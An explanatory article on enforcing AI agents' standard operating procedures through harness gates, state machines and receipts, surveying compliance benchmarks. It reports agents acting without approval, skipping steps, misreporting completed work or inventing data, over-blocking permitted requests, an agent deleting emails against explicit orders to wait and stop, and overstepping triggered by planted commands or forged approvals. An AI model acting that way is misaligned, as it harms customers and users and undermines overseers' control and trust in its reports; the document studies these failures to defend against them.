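# Enforcing an AI agent's workflow with external state machines, permissions and gates

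## What is the difference between telling an agent its procedure and enforcing it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose and call tools until a task ends. People often give agents work that already has a written procedure, such as refunding a customer, changing a booking, checking a contract against a list of requirements or fixing a bug. This standard operating procedure (SOP) sets out the required steps, their order and the conditions for taking them. A developer can write the SOP into the prompt, the text the model reads, and rely on the model to follow it. Or the developer can build the SOP into the software around the model, so that the software blocks any step taken out of order.

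### Where output becomes action

A language model produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into actions. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message without a tool call. The prompt therefore also serves as the record of the job.

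Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool and the results, but not the code that produces them. The developer's program runs the tools, except for a few, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. A program can therefore inspect the model's request and refuse it before anything happens, which is mostly what enforcement means here.

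### One rule, written twice

An agent handles refunds for a shop. Its standard operating procedure has four steps: identify the customer, check that the order is eligible, get a supervisor's approval, and pay. The harness provides one tool for each step. A customer writes that a $620 coffee machine arrived broken, that she has waited three weeks, and that she wants her money today. The model calls the identity tool, then the eligibility tool, and both checks pass. It then calls the payment tool without getting a supervisor's approval.

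Suppose the rule "Never pay a refund before a supervisor has approved it" exists only in the prompt. It probably makes the model less likely to call the refund tool before approval, but it has no other effect. If the model makes the call anyway, the harness receives a well-formed request for a tool on its list and runs it, and the money leaves the account. The model's next output may be an apology or a late request for approval, but neither reverses the payment.

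Now suppose that the harness also contains the rule as a condition:

```
when the model requests pay_refund(charge, amount):
    if the log holds an approval for this charge:
        run the payment
    otherwise:
        refuse, and return "supervisor approval missing"
```

When the same model makes the same early call, the condition fails, so the harness doesn't run the payment function and instead returns the reason for the refusal. The refund agent can then ask the supervisor and pay once the answer arrives. The model is no better at following the procedure than before, but its mistake only wastes a call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way when a user attaches a checking script to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the script denies a command, Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model why.

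In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes the general case for putting the condition outside the model (Brooker, 2026). He grants that careful prompting improves an agent's success rate and lowers its cost, but holds that it cannot bound what the agent does, because people use agents for their flexibility. If code caps every refund at the purchase price, one can work out the largest possible refund without knowing the prompt. This guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to pay out money. In the AWS design, the agent can reach its tools only through a single gateway, because the environment it runs in blocks network traffic to anywhere else.

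AWS sells a product built on this idea, and one of its worked examples resembles the coffee machine. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* starts with a bank's written rule that a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes. The code version denies the refund unless the session's history contains a completed approval call with the same charge number and a result of "true", so a rejected request or an approval for a different charge is not enough.

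Translating a procedure into code can also introduce mistakes, which the code then enforces. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a sample whose stated requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the condition printed beneath it permits only amounts below 500. The check therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which is an over-block (a refusal of an action that the procedure permits). A model following the English sentence would very likely have issued that refund.

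### State machines, guards and receipts

A system can enforce a cap on refund size by checking the request alone, but to enforce "no payment before approval" it needs a record of what happened earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar, the AWS language used in the $500 sample, evaluates each request in isolation, so it can't express rules about sequence. AWS built Dogwood, the language used for the bank's approval rule, so that rules can depend on the agent's past actions.

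A state machine is a common way to keep such a memory. *SHERPA* (2025), a framework for running language models inside structured workflows, uses the textbook definition of a state machine as a model of a system that can be in a finite number of states. The system is in exactly one state at a time, and the designer lists the permitted moves between states, called transitions. A refund case might pass from "unidentified" to "eligible" to "approved" to "paid". A guard is a condition that must hold before a transition or a tool call is allowed, such as "an approval for this charge is on record". A gate is code outside the model that checks the guard and refuses the action when the guard fails. Without a gate, the guard is only an instruction to the model, and nothing enforces it.

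*MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for engineering simulations, is an example of the pattern outside customer service. Its planning agent drafts a plan in one state, moves to another to ask the engineer questions, and returns with the reply. Only after the engineer approves the plan does the agent enter the state that passes it to the next phase. When an agent later carries out the plan, each step is generated and then verified. A step that fails verification goes to a revision state, and it is committed only once it passes.

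A state machine is only as reliable as the evidence that advances it. If the model could move the refund case into "approved" by writing "I have obtained approval", the payment gate would depend on the claim it is supposed to check. Designers therefore rely on receipts, meaning evidence that running a step produces. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) count a step as done only when a valid record of its execution exists, and a claim of completion in prose changes nothing. The log behind Dogwood comes close to this. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the log records a permitted action that completes as a "response" and a denied one as an "error", and an error does not satisfy a rule that requires an earlier response.

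Some steps, such as a customer giving consent, leave no tool output, only a message. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that guides customer-service agents through company policy. The system accepts facts and eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, but takes the customer's own choices from her messages. A second language model makes these judgements, so evidence from messages is weaker than a payment reference.

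### Four strengths of influence

Once software keeps track of the state, the designer still has to choose what to do with it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four strengths with which the state of a task can reach an agent. For the refund agent at the moment when approval is missing, they look like this:

| Strength | What the model receives | If the model calls the payment tool now |
|---|---|---|
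| Transcript | The procedure and the conversation so far | The payment runs |
| Checklist | Also a current list: identity done, eligibility done, approval open, payment blocked | The payment runs |
| Directive | Instead of the list, one instruction derived from the state: "Payment is blocked; get approval first" | The payment runs |
| Gate | The same instruction | The harness refuses the payment |

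With only a transcript, the model has to work out which steps are finished. A checklist shows it which steps are finished, but the model must still work out what an open item means for the current request. A directive states that too, but the model can still disobey it. Zhang and colleagues call this third arrangement a "directive gate", although it refuses nothing. Only an actual gate changes what happens after a wrong call. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, models that did not reason before each turn generally did better under arrangements with stronger influence, though this order did not hold on every benchmark.

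The line between a directive and a gate can be unclear. PolicyGuide removes the first unauthorised call that would change a customer's account, returns guidance on the missing step, and then switches the check off until the customer's next message. If the agent ignores the guidance and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the mode advisory. On the coffee machine, the first early payment would fail but an immediate second attempt would succeed, so this mode is closer to a forceful directive than to a gate in the sense used here.

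Conventional software had the strongest form of enforcement long before language models. Workflow engines such as Airflow and Temporal keep a job's state outside any prompt and enforce it, and Zhang and colleagues place these engines at the gate end of their scale. However, a developer must lay out the steps in advance, and an unexpected exception can leave the workflow stuck. For Brooker, this weakness is the reason to want an agent at all.

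### Three ways to break a procedure

The refund agent can act too early by calling the payment tool before approval, skip a required step entirely, or claim that a step was completed when it never ran, for instance by telling the customer that a supervisor has signed off. One lapse may involve all three, but they need different remedies, and refusing a tool call fully prevents only the first.

Gates exist to stop an agent from acting too early. If the guard is correct and every route to the tool passes through the gate, the agent cannot make the payment early, whatever the model outputs.

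Skipped steps are harder to prevent, because a monitor of this kind can refuse an action but cannot force one. Zhang and colleagues take that limit from older work in computer security. A gate on payment gives the agent a reason to go back for a missing approval. But if the agent ends the conversation instead, the gate has no action to refuse, and a customer with a valid claim gets no money. Dogwood has the same limit for now. According to InfoQ, rules about what must eventually happen are planned for the language but not yet available.

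Some skipped steps have no guarded action after them. Kang and colleagues give the example of telephone support, where the agent should diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the repair, but may never change anything in the company's own systems. A check on account changes would then miss any skipped step. How much this matters depends on the business. In the policies of a widely used customer-service benchmark, they classed 54.0% of the telecom requirements as ordered workflow, against 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the shop. Simple prerequisites, such as confirming identity before changing an order, are often easy to check at the final tool call, although the agent then gets the error late.

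A more reliable way to prevent skipped steps is to have code run them instead of the model. Claude Code's hooks can do this on a small scale. Anthropic describes these scripts as making certain actions always happen at fixed points in the agent's cycle. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to the whole workflow, with an ordinary program controlling the sequence and calling the model only where the task needs judgement or language. The program would run the identity check, the eligibility check and the request for approval, and the model would read the customer's complaint and draft the reply. They argue that a rule in a prompt can only make compliance probable, whereas a program executes its steps as written. They are right about what each method can guarantee, but this doesn't establish how likely a given model is to follow a given procedure. They concede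 that capable models follow a three-step recipe most of the time, and that exploratory tasks with no known structure may be better left to the model.

False claims are the hardest failure for a gate on tool calls to catch, because the agent's prose does not pass through it. Qi and colleagues describe coding agents that report a problem as solved before running the test that would confirm it. Requiring receipts limits the damage inside the system, because an agent that writes "approved" without one cannot unlock the payment. But the agent can still falsely tell a customer that her refund is on its way.

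Some claims take the form of actions, and a gate can refuse those. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of tools at the company Imprint, describes a model instructed to look up the status of proposed code changes and mark the merged ones in a chat channel. It sometimes marked unmerged changes, and colleagues then skipped work that still needed their review. Each mark was a tool call, so a gate could have checked the change's recorded status and blocked the false marks. The team moved the sequence into a script instead.

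If an agent isn't told promptly that a step was refused, it can falsely claim that the step succeeded. When Zhang and colleagues' gate refused a step but didn't notify the model until the next turn, most of the replies their smaller model had attached to refused steps implied that the work had been done. Notifying the model within the same turn removed the problem.

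## How reliably do models follow a procedure that exists only in the prompt?

Suppose the refund agent, with the approval rule only in its prompt, pays the customer the $620 she is owed without asking a supervisor, who would have agreed. Some researchers would score this run as a success and others as a failure, and the choice greatly changes the published figures. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found in *Beyond Task Completion* that Mistral-Large-3's success rate on one set of customer-service runs fell from 68% to 16% under stricter scoring.

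### What counts as following the procedure

The simplest measure compares the database at the end of a run with the one a correct run would have left. A program can do this easily, but an unapproved refund may well pass if the right customer received the right amount.

A stricter measure checks the log of tool calls against the procedure. Researchers draw the procedure as a graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the step that depends on it, and a program checks that every step in the log came after its prerequisites. The unapproved refund fails because the log has a payment with no approval before it. A run is a grounded success if it reaches the correct result and also carries out the prescribed steps.

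Both measures describe a single run, and a model may handle the same request differently the next time. Researchers therefore also report pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed. A shop needs this measure if it wants to treat all customers with the same complaint alike. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds, suits a programmer who can throw away failed attempts.

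A model's average success rate can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes every time. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times on each retail task in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent's prompt contains the company's policy. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of runs by the benchmark's own scoring. It succeeded in all four runs on 58% of the tasks, in some but not all runs on 34%, and in none on 8%.

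### How small lapses add up

A model that complies with nearly every step can still break the procedure in many of its jobs. If it complies with each step 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through 20 steps without a lapse is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

so about one job in three contains at least one lapse. To get through 95% of such jobs cleanly, the model would have to comply with each step about 99.7% of the time.

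Independence is a strong assumption, though. With the same 98% average per step, the share of clean jobs could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no job contains more than one lapse, because each of the 20 steps then spoils a different 2% of jobs, or 40% in all, and it is 98% if all the lapses fall in the same 2% of jobs.

Mistakes are likely to cluster to some extent across the steps of a run. A model that misreads a clause of the policy will probably misread it each time the clause comes up, and an early mistake stays in the transcript, where it can mislead the model at later steps. GPT-5 also tended to fail on the same tasks across repeated runs. If every run had an independent 79% chance of success, four in a row would succeed 39% of the time, but the measured figure was 58%.

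An average can also hide one bad step. If a model always follows 19 steps of a procedure but follows one other step only 60% of the time, average compliance per step is 98%, but only 60% of jobs follow the whole procedure. When deciding where to put a gate, the worst step's compliance rate matters more than the average.

### The same rules in prose and in code

To score an agent automatically, researchers need an answer key based on the procedure. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one for *AgentOrca*, the first release of a benchmark they later renamed SOPBench, by writing every rule in both English and code. In their "prompt system", the agent reads the rules in English, and any call it makes runs. In a parallel "program system" with the same tools and database, code checks the rules before each action. The program system is used only to establish what a compliant agent would have done.

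The rules combine conditions in four ways, which can be nested:

| Combination | Meaning | Example from a vehicle-licensing office |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One condition must hold | Renew a vehicle's registration only if it has valid insurance |
| And | All the conditions must hold | Book a driving test only if the applicant is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test |
| Or | Any one condition is enough | Accept either the account password or the social security number |
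| Chain | The agent must verify the conditions in a fixed order | Before renewing insurance, verify that the user has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle is currently insured |

Li and colleagues generate test cases by making each condition true or false in turn and having a language model write customer data to match, so in many cases the agent should refuse. A run passes only if it meets three requirements: the agent took no action that the code would have blocked, the final database matches the program system's, and the order of calls fits the graph of prerequisites. The third requirement rules out runs that succeed by luck, such as one that books a driving test without checking the age of an applicant who turns out to be old enough.

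The early scores are now out of date, but they varied widely by model and domain. Across 663 tasks in five domains, GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 42% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 72% of the bank tasks but only 33% of the library tasks. OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks. Li and colleagues tested it only on those tasks because of its cost. GPT-4o passed 74% of the same tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 39%.

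The latest version, *SOPBench* (June 2025), tests 18 models on more than 900 cases across seven domains. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high still led, other strong models passed between 30% and 50%, and small models did much worse. Users could also easily talk agents into ignoring the rules.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports results separately for forbidden and permitted tasks, which a single pass rate would combine. Across SOPBench's seven domains, the model with the procedure in its prompt correctly held back on 94% of the tasks that the procedure forbids, but completed only 64% of those it permits. The paper attributes this shortfall to over-blocking. So the rule in the prompt did stop most forbidden actions here, and the model failed more often on customers' valid requests. A gate would not have prevented those failures, because it can only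 refuse actions.

Some failures come from how the procedure is written. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote SOPBench's procedures as pseudo-code, a structured notation halfway between English and a program. The rewrite raised the score on the bank tasks from 70.4 to 86.4, even with no software to enforce the procedure. This was the largest gain they saw from rewriting, and the new text did no significant harm in any case. A low score on a prompt-only test may therefore mean that the prompt needs rewriting.

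### Right result, wrong procedure

Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule on the way. They applied six further tests to runs that τ-bench had scored as successes, and counted a success as corrupt if it failed any one of them. To pass, the agent had to obey the policy in its actions, describe the policy correctly, have done what it said it had done, report data such as prices and dates as the tools had returned them, respect the customer's stated wishes, and answer the customer's direct questions.

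| Model | Retail, τ-bench's score | Retail, corrupt successes removed | Airline, τ-bench's score | Airline, corrupt successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on τ-bench's own measure, but lower once corrupt successes are excluded. Excluding them reduces consistency the most. GPT-5 then succeeded in all four runs on 24% of retail tasks, down from 58%, and no other result was higher than 24%.

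These figures count a misquoted fee rule as heavily as a forbidden refund, so the top figure of 78% is not the share of successes that involved an unauthorised action. The first of the six tests most directly measures whether agents obey the procedure when they act, and Cao and colleagues report it for all runs, successful or not. GPT-5 complied with the policy in 91% of retail runs and 84% of airline runs. Kimi-K2-Thinking complied in 73% and 77%, and Mistral-Large-3 in 50% and 36%.

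The models also failed in different ways. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and sorted the violations. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that the policy disallowed (35%). It also often promised an action once the customer had confirmed it, then never made the tool call. Kimi-K2-Thinking's most common violation was misstating the policy (48%). Mistral-Large-3's was giving invented or wrong data (28%), including incorrect refund amounts and made-up flight details.

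A gate on tool calls would miss most of these violations. Disallowed actions made up 24% to 35% of them, depending on the model, and nearly all the rest involved what the agent told the customer or failed to do.

GPT-5 judged all six tests, including its own runs. The manual reading confirmed 94% to 95% of its corruption verdicts in the airline domain, so false alarms were rare. But that reading covered only runs GPT-5 had flagged, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The benchmark's simulated customer also sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, which stopped the agent from carrying it out and occasionally produced a success by accident.

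### The steps that go missing

A language model is a convenient judge but is less dependable on strict rules about the order of steps, particularly when the run is long. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write the checks in advance, so an ordinary program can do the scoring.

GPT-5.4 reads part of a manual, invents a concrete request and lists the checks that a compliant run must pass. In one example, an employee asks for a monitor that the company already has in stock. The checks require the agent to look at the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor, and forbid a purchase order.

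GPT-5.4 can get the checks wrong, so Anand and colleagues have it separately describe the same passage as a kind of state machine, which sets out what must hold before each tool call and what changes afterwards. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls that one description allows and the other rejects. If a sequence passes the checks but violates the state machine's rules, either the checks are too loose or the state machine is too strict. If the state machine allows a sequence that only one check rejects, that check may be too strict. The model proposes repairs for up to five rounds, and the pipeline sets aside any remaining disagreements for a person to review.

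The benchmark includes 285 of the 703 generated tasks. If the model made the same mistake in both descriptions, the solver would not detect it. Anand and colleagues inspected every task the pipeline approved and found no such case, though they removed a few tasks for other defects.

They then ran six models on all 285 tasks, five times each. None reached very high compliance. The models failed 10,895 checks, or about 1.3 per run, on tasks that averaged between three and six checks. In 76% of the failures, a required call was missing, or an ordering rule failed because the call it referred to never happened. This suggests that models skip steps far more often than they take them in the wrong order, though the 76% is probably somewhat inflated because a call to the right tool with the wrong arguments also counts as missing.

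Weaker models especially tended to write before reading, which means calling a tool that changes records before any tool that looks something up. The refund agent would do this if it paid before opening the order. Qwen3.6:36B never did this on the airline and retail tasks, and it scored highest of the six models on both. Anand and colleagues think its developers may have trained it to read first, and that other open models could learn to do the same. This is plausible, but a generally better model would also look things up first, so the comparison can't show that reading first caused the higher scores.

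Wang, Tang and colleagues found the same kind of failure outside customer service with *SOP-Maze*, a benchmark of 397 cases from 23 real business procedures. They call one class of error "route blindness", in which models struggle to follow the procedure's path.

### Longer procedures are not always harder

Long procedures are not always the hardest to follow, although the arithmetic of compounding errors suggests they should be. In MANTRA, all six models did worst on the customer-service tasks, even though those manuals are short (the retail manual has 1,158 words, against 16,644 for one on aircraft cabin safety). Anand and colleagues attribute this to the customer-service tools, which are more complex and harder to use correctly.

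Amazon's *SOP-Bench*, which is unrelated to the similarly named SOPBench, shows the same thing more sharply. Experts in 12 business domains, from patient intake to hazardous goods, drafted its procedures, and a language model generated the tools and data for the experts to check. In the first release (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), one type of agent completed 27% of tasks on average, and the other, ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning between tool calls, completed 48%. The current version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) has 2,411 tasks and tests newer models. The best combination, Claude 4 Opus with ReAct, averages 72.4%.

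Agents got 84% of tasks right on one of its procedures, which detects abuse of a referral scheme and has 28 steps and 12 decision points. They got 28% right on another, for annotating video, which has 8 steps and 2 decision points. The video procedure's text is longer, and only 6 of its 26 tools are relevant. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%. They acknowledge that the two procedures differ in too many respects to isolate a single cause, but the number of steps clearly isn't the main one.

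*One Step at a Time* (2026) starts from SOP-Bench's uneven scores and proposes that models struggle with vague instructions more than with complicated procedures. The improvement that Yu and colleagues got from pseudo-code fits this view.

### When the benchmark misses the mistake

SOP-Bench's success rate measures only whether the agent's final answer was correct, so an agent that departs from the procedure, for example by not using the prescribed tools, can still be counted as successful.

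*MENTOR* (2026), a study of software that guards agents, found another flaw in the benchmark while running four open-weight models on it. In several patient-intake tasks, the agent has to look up details such as the patient's insurance and pass them to a registration tool. The paper reports that this tool ignores its inputs and always returns the correct stored answer for the patient. The scorer checks only what tools return, so an agent could register a patient with the wrong insurance details and still get full marks.

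Patient intake is also the domain where Nandi and colleagues report a score of 100% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The agent may have done everything right, but we can't conclude that from the score. The flaw can only inflate scores, so it can't explain the low ones in other domains.

Benchmarks other than SOP-Bench have similar defects. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited the code of several agent benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it found that the developers had disabled a tool's check that a phone line is active before the agent adds data to it. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-record tasks, a tool reported that a change had "executed successfully" when it had written nothing. An agent that relies on that message and tells the patient the change was made is making a false claim because of a fault in the tool.

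### Newer models

None of the papers that introduced these benchmarks has scores for the leading models of autumn 2026. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all from 2025. The newest model Nandi and colleagues tested is Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025. The newest models in the SOPBench paper are from the first half of that year.

Predicting how newer models will do from the older scores is risky because those scores show no consistent trend. On SOPBench, reasoning models scored much higher than the models before them. On SOP-Bench, by contrast, newer models often scored lower. With ReAct, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 68.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63.3%, both below the older Claude 4 Opus. Nandi and colleagues used the same agent design for every model, so the newer ones might have done better in a harness built for them. A company that replaces its model would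 have to test the new one on its own procedure, since it might follow that procedure less well than the old one.

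## Under what conditions do agents skip steps or exceed their instructions?

A refund agent that asks for approval in a short, simple case may pay without it when its prompt is crowded, its conversation is long or the approval is hard to get. It may forget the rule, either because the rule has dropped out of the prompt or because it is still there but no longer affects what the model does. It may misread the rule, for example by taking a customer's remark that "the manager said it was fine" for an approval. Or it may override the rule, interpreting it correctly but paying anyway. A gate on the payment would block the unapproved payment in all three cases. A designer who relies on the prompt needs to know which one happened, because repeating the rule helps against forgetting and rewording it helps against misreading, but neither reliably prevents overriding.

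### Many instructions at once

*Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, distinguishes six sources of an agent's instructions, including the platform's defaults, the developer's system prompt, the tool descriptions, the project's files and the user's request. Each source can add rules independently of the others.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time and used a program to check each one. With seven constraints, even the strongest model satisfied all of them less than half the time, and 12 of the 15 models had already fallen below half by three constraints. With eight constraints, models that met each one about 41% of the time met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If the failures were independent, that figure would be about 0.08%, so failures tend to occur together, perhaps because some sets of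 constraints are much easier than others.

In other tests, the decline appears at higher rule counts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models' compliance held steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models complied less once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Most models followed rules more reliably at the start of a list, but Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones.

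Most of these rules concern the text of a single answer, and all of them apply at once. A refund procedure may have 30 rules, but only a few matter at any given call, so seven constraints isn't a limit on the length of a procedure. Added load hurt performance more on constraints that a model must track throughout an answer than on simple yes-or-no decisions. That finding probably carries over to procedures, because an agent must keep track of which steps are finished.

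AgentIF comes closer to real agent work. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), it combines the system prompts of real agent applications with a user's request, so its long instructions include conditional rules and rules about tools. *Instruction Capacity* also reports that when requirements pile up and compliance falls, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%. If the same wording works when repeated there, the original failure looks more like forgetting than misreading.

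### When the rule drops out of the prompt

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job approaches this limit, many harnesses use compaction, in which a language model replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary needs to include the task and the progress so far, but it may leave out a standing rule that is irrelevant to the next step.

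Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave an agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then some unrelated work, and then a request that the rule forbade. Across seven models and nine such tasks, no agent broke the rule while it was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

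Chen then tested whether the violations came from losing the rule or from the length of the conversation. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long conversation without compaction. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1's good score also depended on its own summaries. On five company-specific rules, its violation rate was 7% when it worked from its own summary and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The harness doesn't compact the system message, so rules placed there were not lost.

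*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern with five models. Agents stayed within their limits when they had the full history or a summary that kept the constraints. They exceeded those limits substantially more often only when the summary omitted the constraints.

Neither result shows that length is harmless. Chen's long conversation had only 5,900 tokens (words or pieces of words), while many models accept more than 100,000. Chen also cites Gamage (2026), who found that models followed prohibitions less as conversations went on and attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. Exactly how compliance declines is less certain. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces a curve popular on blogs, in which compliance collapses between the 5th and 20th turn, to an illustrative example.

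Estimates of how often compaction drops a rule differ widely. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserted constraints into long conversations and found that summaries kept 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of the user's constraints. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the conversations in *Lost in Context Compaction* were made by joining separate ones and then adding a constraint unrelated to the topic, whereas a real user's constraints usually concern the work at hand.

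In the coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that constraints on how the agent reaches its result survived least often. A standard operating procedure consists largely of such constraints. An agent that loses a description of the product can partly recover it from the files it has already written, but those files don't contain a rule about asking for approval.

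### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to her email, to suggest messages to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent removed hundreds of emails anyway. Ahmed (2026) reports in Fortune's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and TechCrunch could not independently verify it (*A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*).

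Yue wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible, but she wasn't certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed one.

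Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. In the screenshots quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, Yue writes "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything", and the agent's next message is a plan to keep looping until it has cleared everything old. These orders were new, so an earlier compaction could not have removed them. The agent may have overridden them, or the harness may not have passed them to the model in time.

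Wang, Zhang and colleagues recreated the situation in 100 sessions with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent received Yue's rule and had tools to list, read and delete emails. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user message told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

No agent deleted an email before compaction, but 30 of the 100 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had dropped the rule. Summaries dropped the rule in 75 sessions overall, and agents deleted emails in 37% of those, compared with 8% of the sessions where the summary kept it. This suggests that Yue's explanation is possible, though it can't show what happened in her inbox.

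Thirteen agents still deleted emails when the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule to wait, so they can't have lost the rule. In one session that Wang, Zhang and colleagues print, the summary had also changed the job from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. An agent with that summary would have had both a rule to wait and a task to delete emails. It might have taken the user's message to continue as permission, or put the task ahead of the rule.

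### An agent with its instructions intact

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions when no software stops them. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, draws on 44 real cases in which a well-meaning user gave an agent a job and the agent did something outside that job. The cases came from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers.

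Each case was rewritten as a contract with three parts: the user's instruction, the results that count as completing it, and the actions the user did not authorise. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The contract lists posting a reply from the user's account as unauthorised, even if the agent then finds the right fix.

Each scenario puts one of 14 kinds of pressure on the agent, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call situational triggers:

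| Source of the pressure | Triggers |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions or settings | A vague limit; a phrase with two plausible meanings; an expired instruction that still seems to apply; goals that conflict; a standing setting that conflicts with the current request |
| Ordinary surroundings | Information from another session; more material than the agent can keep in view; a tempting item next to the task; a permitted route that takes longer than a forbidden shortcut; a tool that has changed since its documentation; a change in social setting; someone without authority who argues for the action |
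| Malicious material | A planted command; a forged policy or approval |

Language models turned the cases into working simulations, then produced variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the trigger, which gave 286 tasks. Two people reviewed 35 of them, and one judged 94% to be well designed and the other 100%. The agent can complete every task without overstepping, but the simulation doesn't block unauthorised actions. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses requests for anything outside the job. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the log and judges separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took a listed unauthorised action. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on authorisation in 97 of them.

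Zhang, Li and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Agents took an unauthorised action in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, which matches the 19.2% reported in the press.

| Model | All runs | Range across harnesses and effort levels | Matched tasks, ordinary pressure | Matched tasks, malicious material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 10.5–19.9% | 18.4% | 11.7% |
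| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 15.7–21.7% | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.8–21.3% | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 19.2–26.6% | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 19.2% | 10.5–26.6% | 23.5% | 17.6% |

Every task derives from a known failure and contains something that invites it, so the 19.2% doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday work. It may also undercount overstepping on these tasks, because the judge checked only for the listed actions.

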